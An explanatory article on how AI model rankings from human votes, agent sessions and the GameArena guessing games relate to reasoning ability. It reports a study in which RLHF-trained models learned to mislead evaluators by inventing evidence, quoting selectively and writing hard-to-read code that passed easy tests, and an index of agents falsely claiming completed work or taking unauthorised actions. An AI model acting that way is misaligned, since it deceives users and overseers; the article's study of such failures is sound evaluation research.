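Training a model to win approval can make its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this standard method, developers train one model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train a second model to produce answers that the first rates highly. The study used two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming.

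In the reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming test, computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model using Chatbot Arena votes and another using people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest available tests, because the students had mostly relied on simple tests in a pilot study.

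| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers like those that win Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Arguments like those people had judged convincing | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs that passed two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

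Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. On the reading questions, one group of evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They had three minutes, which is too short to read the whole passage, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The trained model had learned to invent evidence or quote only what suited its answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests even when it was partly wrong.

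These models are far weaker than today's, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The evaluators also saw one answer at a time, while arena voters see two, and the second may expose a mistake in the first. But the experiment shows that a model trained on arena votes can win more approval without getting more answers right.

Such mistakes can favour the weaker reasoner in a ranking. Suppose half the voters on the reasoning prompts can't tell whether P or Q is right and choose at random. P then wins 35% of the reasoning battles instead of 20%, and its overall lead grows from 10 points to 21.

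### What happened when Arena checked the facts

In July 2026 Arena compared human preference with factual accuracy on a much larger scale. It randomly sampled about 130,000 battles from ordinary chat and 40,000 from its search arena, and extracted more than 2 million claims that someone could check online. AI agents then searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena adjusted these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it had already established.

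About 87% of the claims in ordinary chat were true, and answers averaged five claims. If false claims were spread at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one. Across models, preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena called the two "largely orthogonal", or nearly unrelated. When Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models tended to keep their ranking or rise, while Anthropic's and Google's tended to keep theirs or fall.

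Most of the models voters ranked highest lost points under this adjustment. This could happen even if voters weren't rewarding false claims, because the leaders on one measure usually do less well on another that is only weakly related to it. A model can also avoid false claims by saying very little, which people tend to dislike.

Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights votes at 75% and factual accuracy at 25%. It estimates a single strength for each model from both the votes and a second set of results, where the winner is the answer whose claims are more likely to be true. An answer that makes no checkable claims draws with a truthful answer and beats a false one. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges that the checking is more pedantic than most people would be.

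Using an automated checker to verify a response's claims online helps with errors that voters can't spot, but it doesn't measure reasoning. A solution might make 19 true statements and one false inference that ruins the conclusion. Even if the checker caught the false inference, the solution's accuracy, averaged over its claims, would be 95%. The checker also skips claims it can't verify online, which may include much of an argument about the user's own situation.

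### Seventh in one ranking, first in another

A model's arena rank can differ widely from its benchmark results, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the model had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. In the week of 16 to 22 November, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 seventh on Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard.

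Fable 5.2 ranked seventh but was close to the top. It had 1503 points, give or take 9, from 5,216 votes. Only the top two models' intervals were entirely above its own, so it could plausibly have ranked as high as third. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was 24 points ahead, so it should win about 53 of every 100 votes between the two.

The same week's rankings for other tasks were very different. Fable 5.2 was first for building the visible part of websites and in Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer jobs. Its 5-point lead on websites was within the margin of error, but it was well ahead of second place in Agent Arena. The text ranking may therefore reflect the kinds of questions people ask there more than any general failure by voters to recognise a capable model. If both Carbon and Fable 5.2 can easily answer a typical question, voters have to choose between them on something else.

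Rankings based on human votes and rankings based on task performance can also agree. In June 2026, Doroshenko's newsletter on benchmark scores listed the earlier Claude Fable 5 as the new leader on both Chatbot Arena's text ranking and FrontierSWE, a software test. In early September, IT之家 reported that it was still first in the text ranking, by 2 points.

We can't tell from one model's change of place which obstacle is responsible. The Epoch index combines tests of many abilities, so it isn't a pure measure of reasoning either. The gap does show that leading a chat arena is different from leading a broad set of tests, but it doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Carbon reasons better or worse than Fable 5.2.

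### Votes and tests on the same ten chatbots

Huang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by collecting votes and running 20 benchmarks on the same chatbots. Ten AI agents had trained these chatbots from one unfinished model for RSI Arena. Each agent had 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 to spend on calls to its own model. The agents' instructions were to train the strongest model they could, without naming any particular test, which made it harder to aim for a narrow target.

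To combine the benchmarks, they measured how far each chatbot had moved from the unfinished model's score towards that of NVIDIA's finished version. A chatbot that scored 50% on a test where the unfinished model scored 40% and NVIDIA's version 60% had closed half the gap. Each chatbot's overall progress was the median share of the gap it closed across 12 tests of ability.

Progress had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings. With only ten chatbots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. WildBench, a set of chat requests whose answers are judged by a language model, correlated much more closely with the ratings, at 0.95. Scores on competition mathematics did not track the ratings. The chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a set of 30 mathematics problems, came eighth in the votes.

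That result fits the story of P and Q, but there are other explanations. The arena limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, while on the benchmarks an answer that reached the initial limit got another attempt with up to 65,536. A chatbot that needed a long calculation to solve AIME problems may therefore have had no room for one in the arena. The best score may also have been partly luck, since there were only 30 problems.

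The researchers tried to exclude careless votes by counting only those from people who had had time to read both answers. They also sometimes included an off-topic answer to see whether voters noticed, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks in the first stage. This is good evidence that they were reading, but recognising an answer about the wrong subject is much easier than finding a mistake in a mathematical argument.

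Between the first stage and the second, changes in human ratings were not clearly related to changes in benchmark progress (a correlation of −0.19). Benchmarks can also fail to measure what they are meant to. One chatbot's benchmark progress fell 18 points, mainly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs required.

RSI Arena reveals little about how the agents reasoned while they trained the chatbots. The agents lost much of their time to memory errors, storage limits and queues. One agent stopped after 12 hours and used 19 hours of processor time, but people rated its chatbot above two whose agents had used about 1,000 hours each.

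### Are harder prompts reasoning prompts?

Arenas can also rank models on a subset of their prompts. Chatbot Arena has categories for hard prompts and for subjects such as coding. If a category could isolate all the reasoning prompts in the P and Q example, P would fall from 10 points ahead to 241 behind. If half the voters still couldn't tell which answer was right, P would be only about 108 behind. A category changes the mix of prompts, but it doesn't help voters judge the answers or see how a model reached them.

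A category's scores may also be too close to separate the leading models. In early September 2026, IT之家 reported that the top three models on code, all from Anthropic, scored 1552, 1552 and 1551.

Choosing the right prompts is hard, too. BenchBuilder is the most fully described attempt. It looks for seven qualities in a prompt:

- a specific request
- knowledge of a particular field
- complexity
- problem-solving
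- creativity
- technical accuracy
- a real-world use

Li and colleagues built the Arena-Hard test from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts in languages other than English, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt a point for every desired quality it had. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged less than five. More than 500 topics remained, and the researchers drew two prompts from each of 250 topics, for a total of 500.

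GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts matched the majority label from three other models 85.6% of the time. The check involved no people, so it shows that models apply the seven labels fairly consistently, but not whether the labels pick out prompts people would find demanding.

A prompt with six of the seven qualities may still lack problem-solving. A request for a historically accurate radio play about a particular mining disaster could be specific, complex, creative and technically demanding without posing a problem to solve. A prompt that involves problem-solving might call for deduction, for finding the most likely explanation, or mainly for remembering how a piece of software works. The scoring does not distinguish between these. The highest-scoring topics included game development and mathematical proofs, which require quite different abilities.

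Arena-Hard then replaces the voter with a language model. The judge first writes its own solution, then uses a five-step scale to compare the tested model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. It judges every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers in case it favours one position. Testing each model takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20.

The selection did make the test more informative. Among 20 leading models of April 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs with confidence, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench. Li and colleagues also built a test from WildChat in the same way and compared it with 250 randomly chosen WildChat prompts. The model ranking from the selected prompts had a correlation of 0.915 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.455 for the random prompts.

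But those correlations use the voters' ranking as the standard. If voters overlook errors in reasoning, a test can correlate highly with their ranking because it misses the same errors. A fixed set of prompts also brings back the risk of contamination, unless someone keeps replacing them.

Research on model judges gives reasons to doubt their verdicts, even though a judge's own solution should help it spot mistakes. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found that model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy, and that their preferences did not correlate with separate tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (August 2026) reported a similar problem with judges of research ideas, using pairs that presented the same idea in different styles. According to Arena's summary of its September 2026 study, model judges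 prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Replacing the voter with a model may therefore remove some blind spots but introduce others.

Arena Expert, introduced in 2025, tests models on what Arena describes as expert-level problems from real work in many fields. A specialist who asks such a question may be able to judge the answer better than a hobbyist could, but expert questions can depend heavily on knowledge. A pharmacist who asks whether two drugs are safe together may need a fact that one model has learned and another hasn't, and very little reasoning. In December 2025, Arena compared models that reason before answering with models that don't, on both expert and general prompts. That comparison may show when extra reasoning time improves answers, but not which kind of reasoning improved.

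### When voters can try the result

Coding arenas ask for something that people can use. A voter who doesn't understand a web page's code can still click its buttons and see whether they work. This reduces the difficulty of checking, and differences between models seem to be larger as a result. In the IT之家 figures for November 2026, the first and tenth models were 26 points apart on text and 81 apart on building web pages. Scores from separate boards aren't directly comparable, but the gaps within each one are:

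| Board | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Predicted win rate for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1503 | 1482 | 53% |
| Web pages | 1824 | 1683 | 69% |

Fable 5.2 used a different reasoning setting on each board, so the task may not account for the whole difference.

In July 2026 Arena added a ranking for complete applications, including the parts users never see. Arena says building them involves multi-step reasoning and tool use. It probably does, but a vote still can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of visual design or familiarity with common software. Trying out a program can also miss errors. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people could run the code and write their own tests, but they still accepted more wrong programs after the model had been trained.

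### Scoring the work as it happens

Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, moves furthest from the original format. A user gives a job to a single agent, which can search the web, write files and run commands. The site assigns a model at random and records what happens, sometimes over hundreds of turns. The user doesn't see a second answer or vote between two models.

In one week, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks. Writing code made up 17.5% of these, research 10.8%, and planning and brainstorming 10.6%, according to Arena. Random assignment keeps any model from getting systematically easier tasks, but it doesn't control which skills the tasks require, so the mix of tasks still affects the results.

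The ranking began with five signals. By November 2026, Arena (2026) listed four:

- how often users confirm that a task is complete
- whether they praise the work more than they complain about it
- how well the agent responds to corrections
- how reliably it runs commands on a computer

For each signal, the site compares a model's sessions with the average across models. It averages these differences, with equal weight, to get a score called net improvement. In the November week, Fable 5.2 ranked first with 27.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second with 19.1%.

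Unlike a vote, two of these signals record something about the steps, but deciding what to count has proved difficult. The correction signal originally measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would have scored 80%, while one that made two and fixed one would have scored 50%. On 30 September Arena began judging every turn it could, so that getting something right the first time also counts.

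The signal for commands changed on 12 October. The old version counted how many turns an agent took to recover from an error, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. The new version counts errors per command and uses a language model to decide whether each failure was the agent's fault. Many models moved in the ranking as a result, although the models themselves had not changed.

Even the improved signal measures only part of an agent's reasoning. A mistyped command counts as a failure but may not reflect a flaw in the agent's plan. An agent that misunderstands a company's accounts can run every command correctly and still produce a confident, wrong forecast. The user may then confirm the task as complete, because users, like voters, can't always check an answer.

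Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as finished. In October it introduced a separate index that counts false claims of completion, unauthorised actions, and statements wrongly attributed to the user. The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. These checks can catch misreporting that a satisfied user might miss, but an agent that reports its work accurately can still reason badly.

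In *Computer Agent Arena*, an academic project, two anonymous agents do the same task on identical virtual desktops, and users watch replays of both before voting for one. According to Paper Notes, a site that summarises research, the project also collects labels for individual steps, which record whether the step was correct and secure and whether the agent corrected itself. These labels can show where a task went wrong. But they describe what the agent did on the screen, so they may not show whether it clicked the wrong button because it misread the page or because it drew the wrong conclusion from what it read.

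## How does GameArena turn play into reasoning data?

GameArena has people play guessing games with a language model, then uses the record of each game to study how the model reasoned. The approach comes from the computer scientist Luis von Ahn, who designed "games with a purpose", which people play for fun while producing useful data as a by-product.

The first of them, the ESP Game, went online in August 2003, when search engines needed descriptions of pictures and software could not yet write them. It showed two strangers the same picture and gave them points whenever both typed the same word (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004, *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*). The players couldn't communicate, so the easiest way to match was to type something they could both see, even though nobody had asked them to describe the picture. If both typed "purse", that word became a label for the picture,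 and later pairs had to find a different one. By July 2008, about 200,000 players had produced more than 50 million labels.

The rules also helped keep the labels accurate. Two strangers are unlikely to settle on the same wrong word, and the site paired players at random so that cheaters could not easily coordinate their answers.

*GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models by adapting three existing games: Akinator, Taboo and Bluffing. In each game, the player has a secret and the model tries to work it out. The rules fix the model's task, whereas a Chatbot Arena user can ask for anything. The researchers can check the model's guess against the secret instead of asking people which response they prefer.

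This answer key is less reliable than the labels in the ESP Game, which a second person had to agree on. In Akinator and Bluffing, only the player knows the secret, so the data depend on the player's honesty. Between July and September 2024, the team collected 2,240 sessions from people it recruited online and paid $8 an hour.

### The three games

| | Akinator | Taboo | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
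| **The player's secret** | An object they have chosen | A word from the site's list | Whether their own statement is true |
| **Who asks** | The model | The player | The model |
| **Limit** | 20 questions, including guesses | 5 questions | 5 questions, then a verdict |
| **The model wins if it** | names the object | names the word, or never says it | judges the statement correctly |
| **Reasoning, according to the team** | Deductive and multi-hop | Abductive and multi-hop | Inductive and multi-hop |

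**Akinator** is named after an online game, running since about 2007, in which a genie guesses the character a player has in mind. In GameArena's version, the player thinks of an object, such as an umbrella or dental floss. The model asks yes-or-no questions, and the player answers yes, no, probably yes, probably no or don't know. The model can guess at any time, but a wrong guess uses up one of its 20 turns. If it runs out of turns, the player has to reveal the object, which discourages cheating.

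Hu and colleagues class this as deductive reasoning because each answer is a premise that narrows the possibilities. It is also multi-hop, because the model must combine answers from many rounds. Psychologists had already used games of twenty questions to study how people learn to search for information, and Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023) had tested ChatGPT on one.

**Taboo** reverses the roles. The site gives the player a word, such as "eggs", and the player tries to make the model say it by asking questions. A question can't contain the word or exceed 140 characters. The player might first ask about common breakfast foods, and the model might say "cereal". If the player then asks about foods that people scramble or fry, the model might say "eggs".

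If the model says the secret word in Taboo, it learns that it has done so and gets a chance to name the word. The player wins only if the model guesses wrong. If the model gets through five questions without saying the word, it wins, even if it has no idea what the word is. GameArena uses Taboo to test abductive reasoning because the model has to find the most likely explanation for a few vague clues.

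In **Bluffing**, the player makes a statement and answers the model's questions as if it were true. One player claimed to have been to space, described the feeling of weightlessness and recalled training in "a spinny thing". The model correctly judged the statement false. GameArena calls this inductive reasoning because the model draws a conclusion from a few observations, any of which may be a lie.

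### Replaying a finished game

A question such as "Is it a kitchen appliance?" reveals little about which objects the model is considering. GameArena therefore uses what it calls retrospective analysis after the game ends. For every round, it gives the same model the conversation up to the end of that round, with the original instructions and settings, and adds a new request.

In Akinator and Taboo, the model is asked to list 5 to 16 candidates, from most to least likely, with an explanation. It can list just one if it is very confident. In Bluffing, the model chooses from "true", "possibly true", "unknown", "possibly false" and "false". It should start from "unknown" and move towards one end as it gathers evidence.

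This works because a language model playing such a game has no memory of it apart from the text, so giving it the same text puts it back in the same position. Asking for a list during play would have made the list part of the conversation, which might have changed the next question. It is harder to know whether a list written afterwards reflects what produced the original question. *GAMEBoT* (2025) avoids relying on such reports by breaking games into smaller problems and checking the model's answers against solutions calculated from fixed rules.

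### A game of Akinator, list by list

In one session, the player thought of an electric guitar and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had to guess it. The table shows what the model learned in each round and where the electric guitar ranked in its list.

| Round | What the model learned | Place of the electric guitar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You can hold it in your hand | Not listed |
| 2 | It is heavier than a book | Not listed |
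| 3 | It is probably not made of metal | Not listed |
| 4 | It probably needs electricity | 4th |
| 5 | It is probably for indoor use | Not listed |
| 6 | It is not a kitchen appliance | Not listed |
| 7 | It is for entertainment | 1st |
| 8 | It is not a gaming console | Not listed |
| 9 | It has no screen | 1st |
| 10 | It produces sound | 1st |
| 11 | It is a musical instrument | 2nd |
| 12 | It is a string instrument | 1st |
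| 13 | Players don't usually use a bow | 1st |
| 14 | It is a guitar | 2nd |
| 15 | The guess "electric guitar" is right | 1st |

The first list contained small things such as a ball, a coin and a ring. The electric guitar appeared in round 4, alongside a power drill and an electric kettle, but disappeared when the model turned to kitchen appliances. It was at the top of the list in round 7 and missing again in round 8, although learning that the object was not a gaming console gave no reason to drop it.

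Hu and colleagues describe the game as a gradual narrowing towards the right object. The lists moved towards the right object more clearly than they narrowed. Even the last list included a ukulele and a banjo, although the player had already confirmed that the object was a guitar.

The win itself goes into the outcome metrics, which are the share of games a model wins and the average number of rounds. The lists provide several procedural metrics:

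- **Recall** is the share of lists that contain the right object. Here it was 9 out of 15, or 60%.
- **Top-5 and top-10 recall** count only lists that place the object in the first five or ten. The guitar was never lower than fourth when it appeared, so both were also 60%. If it had come seventh in two of those lists, top-5 recall would have been 47%.
- **First-appearance round** is the round in which the object first enters a list, in this case the fourth.
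- **Final rank** is the object's place in the last list, in this case first.

GameArena uses the recall rates to measure multi-hop reasoning, because a model has to use earlier answers to keep the right object on its list. It uses first appearance and final rank, where lower numbers are better, to measure deduction, because a good deducer should need fewer premises and end up more certain. Taboo has the same measures, but there first appearance and final rank measure abduction instead of deduction.

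These measures also depend on what counts as a match. In one game of Taboo, the secret word was "Samoa". The player asked about islands near Australia, then about one near New Zealand beginning with S, and finally about obesity rates. Meta's Llama 3 mentioned Samoa in its last answer, then guessed the word and won. But none of its three lists contained "Samoa", though the last had "Samoan" at the top. With strict matching, recall for this game would be zero.

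### What makes a good question?

Akinator has one more metric, for the questions themselves. A question is useless if the answer would be the same for every remaining candidate, while one that splits them evenly between yes and no removes half of them whatever the answer. Sasson and Kenett (2023), in *A Mirror to Human Question Asking*, note that 20 such questions can distinguish 2²⁰ objects, or a little over a million.

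The disparity ratio measures how far a question falls short of an even split. It uses the list that the model gave one round earlier:

disparity ratio = |number of yes objects − number of no objects| / number of objects

If a question would get a yes for three of ten candidates and a no for seven, the ratio is 4/10, or 0.4. Information theory gives another way to value the question. If all the candidates are equally likely and the share that would get a yes is p, the expected information in bits is:

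−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One bit is the amount gained from a perfectly even split.

| Split of ten candidates | Disparity ratio | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 6–4 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 7–3 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 8–2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 9–1 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 10–0 | 1 | 0 |

Slightly uneven questions lose very little information, but the ratio changes by the same amount at every step in the table. Going from a 5–5 split to 6–4 loses 0.03 bits, while going from 9–1 to 10–0 loses 0.47. Small losses still add up over a game. Twenty questions that each split the candidates 7–3 would yield about 17.6 bits on average, enough to pick out one object from about 200,000, compared with about a million for even splits.

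In the guitar game, the model had ten candidates before it asked whether the object was a musical instrument. They included a guitar, a piano or keyboard, a drum set, a toy instrument, a record player and a baby monitor. Whether a toy instrument counts as a musical instrument is debatable. If it does, the split was 4–6 and the ratio was 0.2. If it doesn't, the split was 3–7 and the ratio was 0.4.

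The next question was whether it was a string instrument. Only the guitar on the previous list of eight clearly qualified, which gives a ratio of 0.75. The player said yes, which eliminated the other seven. The player's answer does not affect the ratio, which is reasonable because a question's quality should not depend on a lucky answer.

A more serious limitation is that the ratio counts every candidate equally, although the model has ranked them. Suppose the object has a 50% chance of being a guitar and a 10% chance of being each of five other things. Asking whether it is a guitar yields one bit of information, the most any yes-or-no question can yield, but the question has a poor disparity ratio of 0.67.

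### Scoring a change of mind

For Bluffing, GameArena numbers the five judgments from 1 (true) to 5 (false) and measures each one's distance from the truth. If the statement is false, for example, a judgment of "unknown" (3) has a distance of 2. Final rank here is the distance in the last round, so the best value is 0 instead of 1. Recall is the share of judgments that are correct, and first appearance is the first round with a correct one. Both favour models that commit early, although the instructions tell models to start from "unknown".

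Two further measures describe how the judgments change. The hopping penalty is the average size of the change from one judgment to the next. For the judgments 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, the four changes are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Spearman's coefficient measures whether the distance from the truth tends to rise or fall as the game goes on. It runs from −1, when each judgment is closer than the one before, to 1, when each is further away. The table shows four ways a model might judge the same false statement.

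| Judgments | Final distance | Spearman's coefficient | Hopping penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.5 |
| 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | −0.74 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | Undefined | 0 |

The hopping penalty is useful only alongside a measure of whether the model was right. It can't distinguish the first row from the third, where the model moves just as steadily towards the wrong answer. It also favours a model that never commits to an answer. Over five judgments, a model that stays at unknown gets a perfect 0, while one that starts at unknown and finishes certain gets at least 0.5.

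A real game shows the same problem. A player told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they taught at a middle school and that their favourite topic was precalculus. Claude was suspicious, because pupils usually study precalculus in high school. When the game was replayed round by round, its judgments were possibly false twice, possibly true twice and finally true. These score 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, which gives a penalty of 0.75, the lowest possible for starting at 4 and ending at 1. Claude never reversed direction, so the whole penalty comes from changing its mind.

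The formula for Spearman's coefficient in the GameArena paper also contains an apparent mistake. The standard formula, for N rounds without ties, is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Here d is the difference between the round's position in the game and the rank of its distance among all the distances. The paper subtracts the distance itself instead of its rank. For a false statement and the judgments 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the standard formula correctly gives −1, but the paper's version gives −1.25, which is impossible for a correlation. This may only be a notation error, but anyone repeating the analysis should rank the distances first.

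### Why each game has five sets of instructions

Before the player's first message, the model receives a system prompt that explains the rules and how to play. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another. If every model had the same prompt and it happened to suit Claude, Claude's rank would be partly due to that choice of prompt.

Such details can change which model ranks first on a multiple-choice test. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 questions under 26 reasonable settings, varying the prompt's format, the order of the options and the method of reading the answer. Four models came first under at least one setting, though two of them did so only once and by no more than three questions. The method of reading the answer mattered more than the prompt's format.

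*Flaw or Artifact* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that rigid scoring explained much of the apparent effect of wording. On one test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the range shrank from 65 to 17 percentage points.

Prompts may matter more in GameArena because they also specify what kind of player the model should be. One Akinator prompt includes an instruction to ask imaginative, thought-provoking questions as well as efficient ones, and these aims can conflict. Sasson and Kenett suggest that the original Akinator may ask some odd questions to amuse its players. A model that follows this instruction might ask questions that entertain the player more but split the candidates less evenly.

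Hu and colleagues produced the prompts with DSPy, a programming system that improves prompts automatically. A typical DSPy optimiser tries a task, keeps examples that turn out well, and searches for the best combination of examples and instructions (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, *DSPy*, 2023). In GameArena, a language model judged whether each question or answer followed the rules and how good it was.

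Each of the five models in the study (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2) served as an evaluator, using 200 game sessions. This produced five prompts per game. Model judges tend to prefer their own answers, so using all five kept one model's preferences from shaping every prompt.

The site then randomly chose the game, the model and one of its five prompts for each session. Random choice prevents any model from systematically getting better prompts, and averaging over all five makes a model's score depend less on any single wording.

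It also spreads the data thinly. Three games, five models and five prompts make 75 combinations, so the 2,240 sessions average only about 30 per combination. If a model's true win rate is 50%, luck will typically shift its result over 30 games by about 9 percentage points. Some of the difference between two prompts will therefore be luck, even when one is better.

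## What did GameArena find, and does it isolate reasoning?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall of the five leading 2024 models tested in GameArena. But the scores also reflect things other than reasoning, such as how readily a model commits to a guess. Developers have since replaced all five models, so GameArena's 2,240 sessions are now useful mainly as a test of the method.

### Who won the games

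The table shows the share of games each model won, averaged over its five system prompts. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across those prompts.

| Model | Akinator | Taboo | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.18 | 0.67 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.67 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
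| Mistral Large 2 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

In Hu and colleagues' figures, Gemini finished ahead of GPT-4o in Akinator and Bluffing, and Claude tied for last place in Taboo. This contradicts their statement that Claude and GPT-4o had higher win rates than the other models in all three games.

Most of the gaps are also too small to rank the models. Each model played an average of about 150 sessions per game, and with that many, chance alone typically shifts a win rate by about 4 percentage points. Claude's 4-point lead over Gemini in Akinator is therefore weak evidence that Claude is better at the game. Its 23-point lead over Llama in Bluffing is too large to be explained by chance in the games, but Llama's results varied so much between prompts that a different set of five prompts might have narrowed the gap.

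The Bluffing figures are also hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues don't report what share of the players' statements were true. If two-thirds were true, a model could win 67% of its games by always answering "true", without asking any useful questions.

To check that the results did not depend on which secrets players chose, graduate students picked two sets of 50 sessions for Akinator and two for Bluffing. No model's win rate differed by more than 4 points between the two sets. That is closer than one would expect, because luck alone would separate a model's two win rates by about 8 points on average, even if every model had played 50 games in each set. The sets also overlap, since a microwave, a pool float, a cutting board and a desktop computer appear in both. Two of the statements in the first Bluffing set are "Cantonese" and "Donald Trump", which are neither true nor false. The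 check therefore gives little assurance that a new group of players would produce the same ranking.

### What the candidate lists added

In Akinator, the procedural metrics from the replayed games separated the models more clearly than the win rates did.

| Model | Lists containing the object | First appearance (round) | Final rank | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.8% | 11.6 | 5.3 | 0.57 |
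| GPT-4o | 20.3% | 12.0 | 6.6 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.8% | 12.1 | 5.4 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.9% | 14.7 | 9.9 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 6.5% | 18.1 | 7.1 | 0.62 |

Claude led on every measure except the disparity ratio, which scores how evenly a question divides the candidates. The five models hardly differed on this ratio, and their questions were about as uneven as one that splits ten candidates 8–2. Mistral's questions were only slightly worse than Claude's, although Claude won 55% of its games and Mistral won 2%.

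Mistral's average final rank was better than Llama's, which is odd because Mistral almost never won. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they handled games in which the right object never appeared on a list when they calculated the average. If they left those games out, a weak model would look better than it was.

The order was different in Taboo. Llama's lists included the correct word 71% of the time, Claude's 69%, Mistral's 66%, and GPT-4o's and Gemini's about 56% each. At least one of the Taboo figures is wrong, because Gemini's top-10 recall (56.3%) is higher than its overall recall (55.6%), and any word in the first ten on a list also counts toward overall recall.

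In Bluffing, the models were often far from the truth. A model that always answered "unknown" would finish 2 steps from the right answer on the five-step scale. Claude (1.47 steps away on average) and Gemini (1.62) did better than that, but GPT-4o (2.06) and Llama (2.57) did worse. Llama's judgments also tended to move away from the truth as it asked more questions.

### Are players more productive than voters?

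Hu and colleagues also argued that games collect data more efficiently than votes do. They found that from 26 August to 1 September 2024, 86.9% of GameArena sessions produced useful data, compared with 4% of Chatbot Arena conversations.

The comparison favours GameArena in two ways. Its players were paid, so they had a reason to finish, whereas Chatbot Arena's visitors were unpaid and many had probably come to use a chatbot for free. The criteria for "useful" data also differed. A GameArena session counted if the player finished the game and reported the result, while a Chatbot Arena conversation counted if it contained at least one vote. If a visitor got a good answer and left without voting, the conversation didn't count as useful.

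A low rate also matters less when there are many visitors. GameArena collected about 224 sessions a week, while Chatbot Arena collected roughly 6,000 votes a week in its first nine months. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to the two platforms on the same terms, then measure how much each hour of their time helps distinguish the models.

The researchers surveyed 100 participants who each played at least three rounds of one randomly chosen game and voted on pairs of answers in Chatbot Arena. Over 70% liked the games, while 45% liked voting. More than 80% were satisfied with the games, compared with fewer than 40% for Chatbot Arena.

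That difference is too large to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that guessing games are more fun than comparing answers on request. It is weaker evidence about Chatbot Arena's ordinary users, because the participants could write their own questions or borrow from a list of samples but had no particular need for an answer. Somebody who wants help with a job application may find two drafts more useful than a game of Taboo. More than half the participants said they would like to play often, but the survey did not measure whether they came back without pay.

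### How closely do the rankings agree?

If GameArena measures reasoning, its ranking should resemble those from other reasoning tests. Hu and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Five models make ten pairs, so if two rankings agree on nine and disagree on one, τ is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8.

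GameArena compares its benchmark with Chatbot Arena, LiveBench's reasoning questions and the science test GPQA. LiveBench-Reasoning and GPQA ranked the five models identically, so they share a column.

| GameArena ranking | Chatbot Arena | LiveBench-Reasoning and GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Akinator, win rate | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Akinator, procedural | 0.6 | 0.8 |
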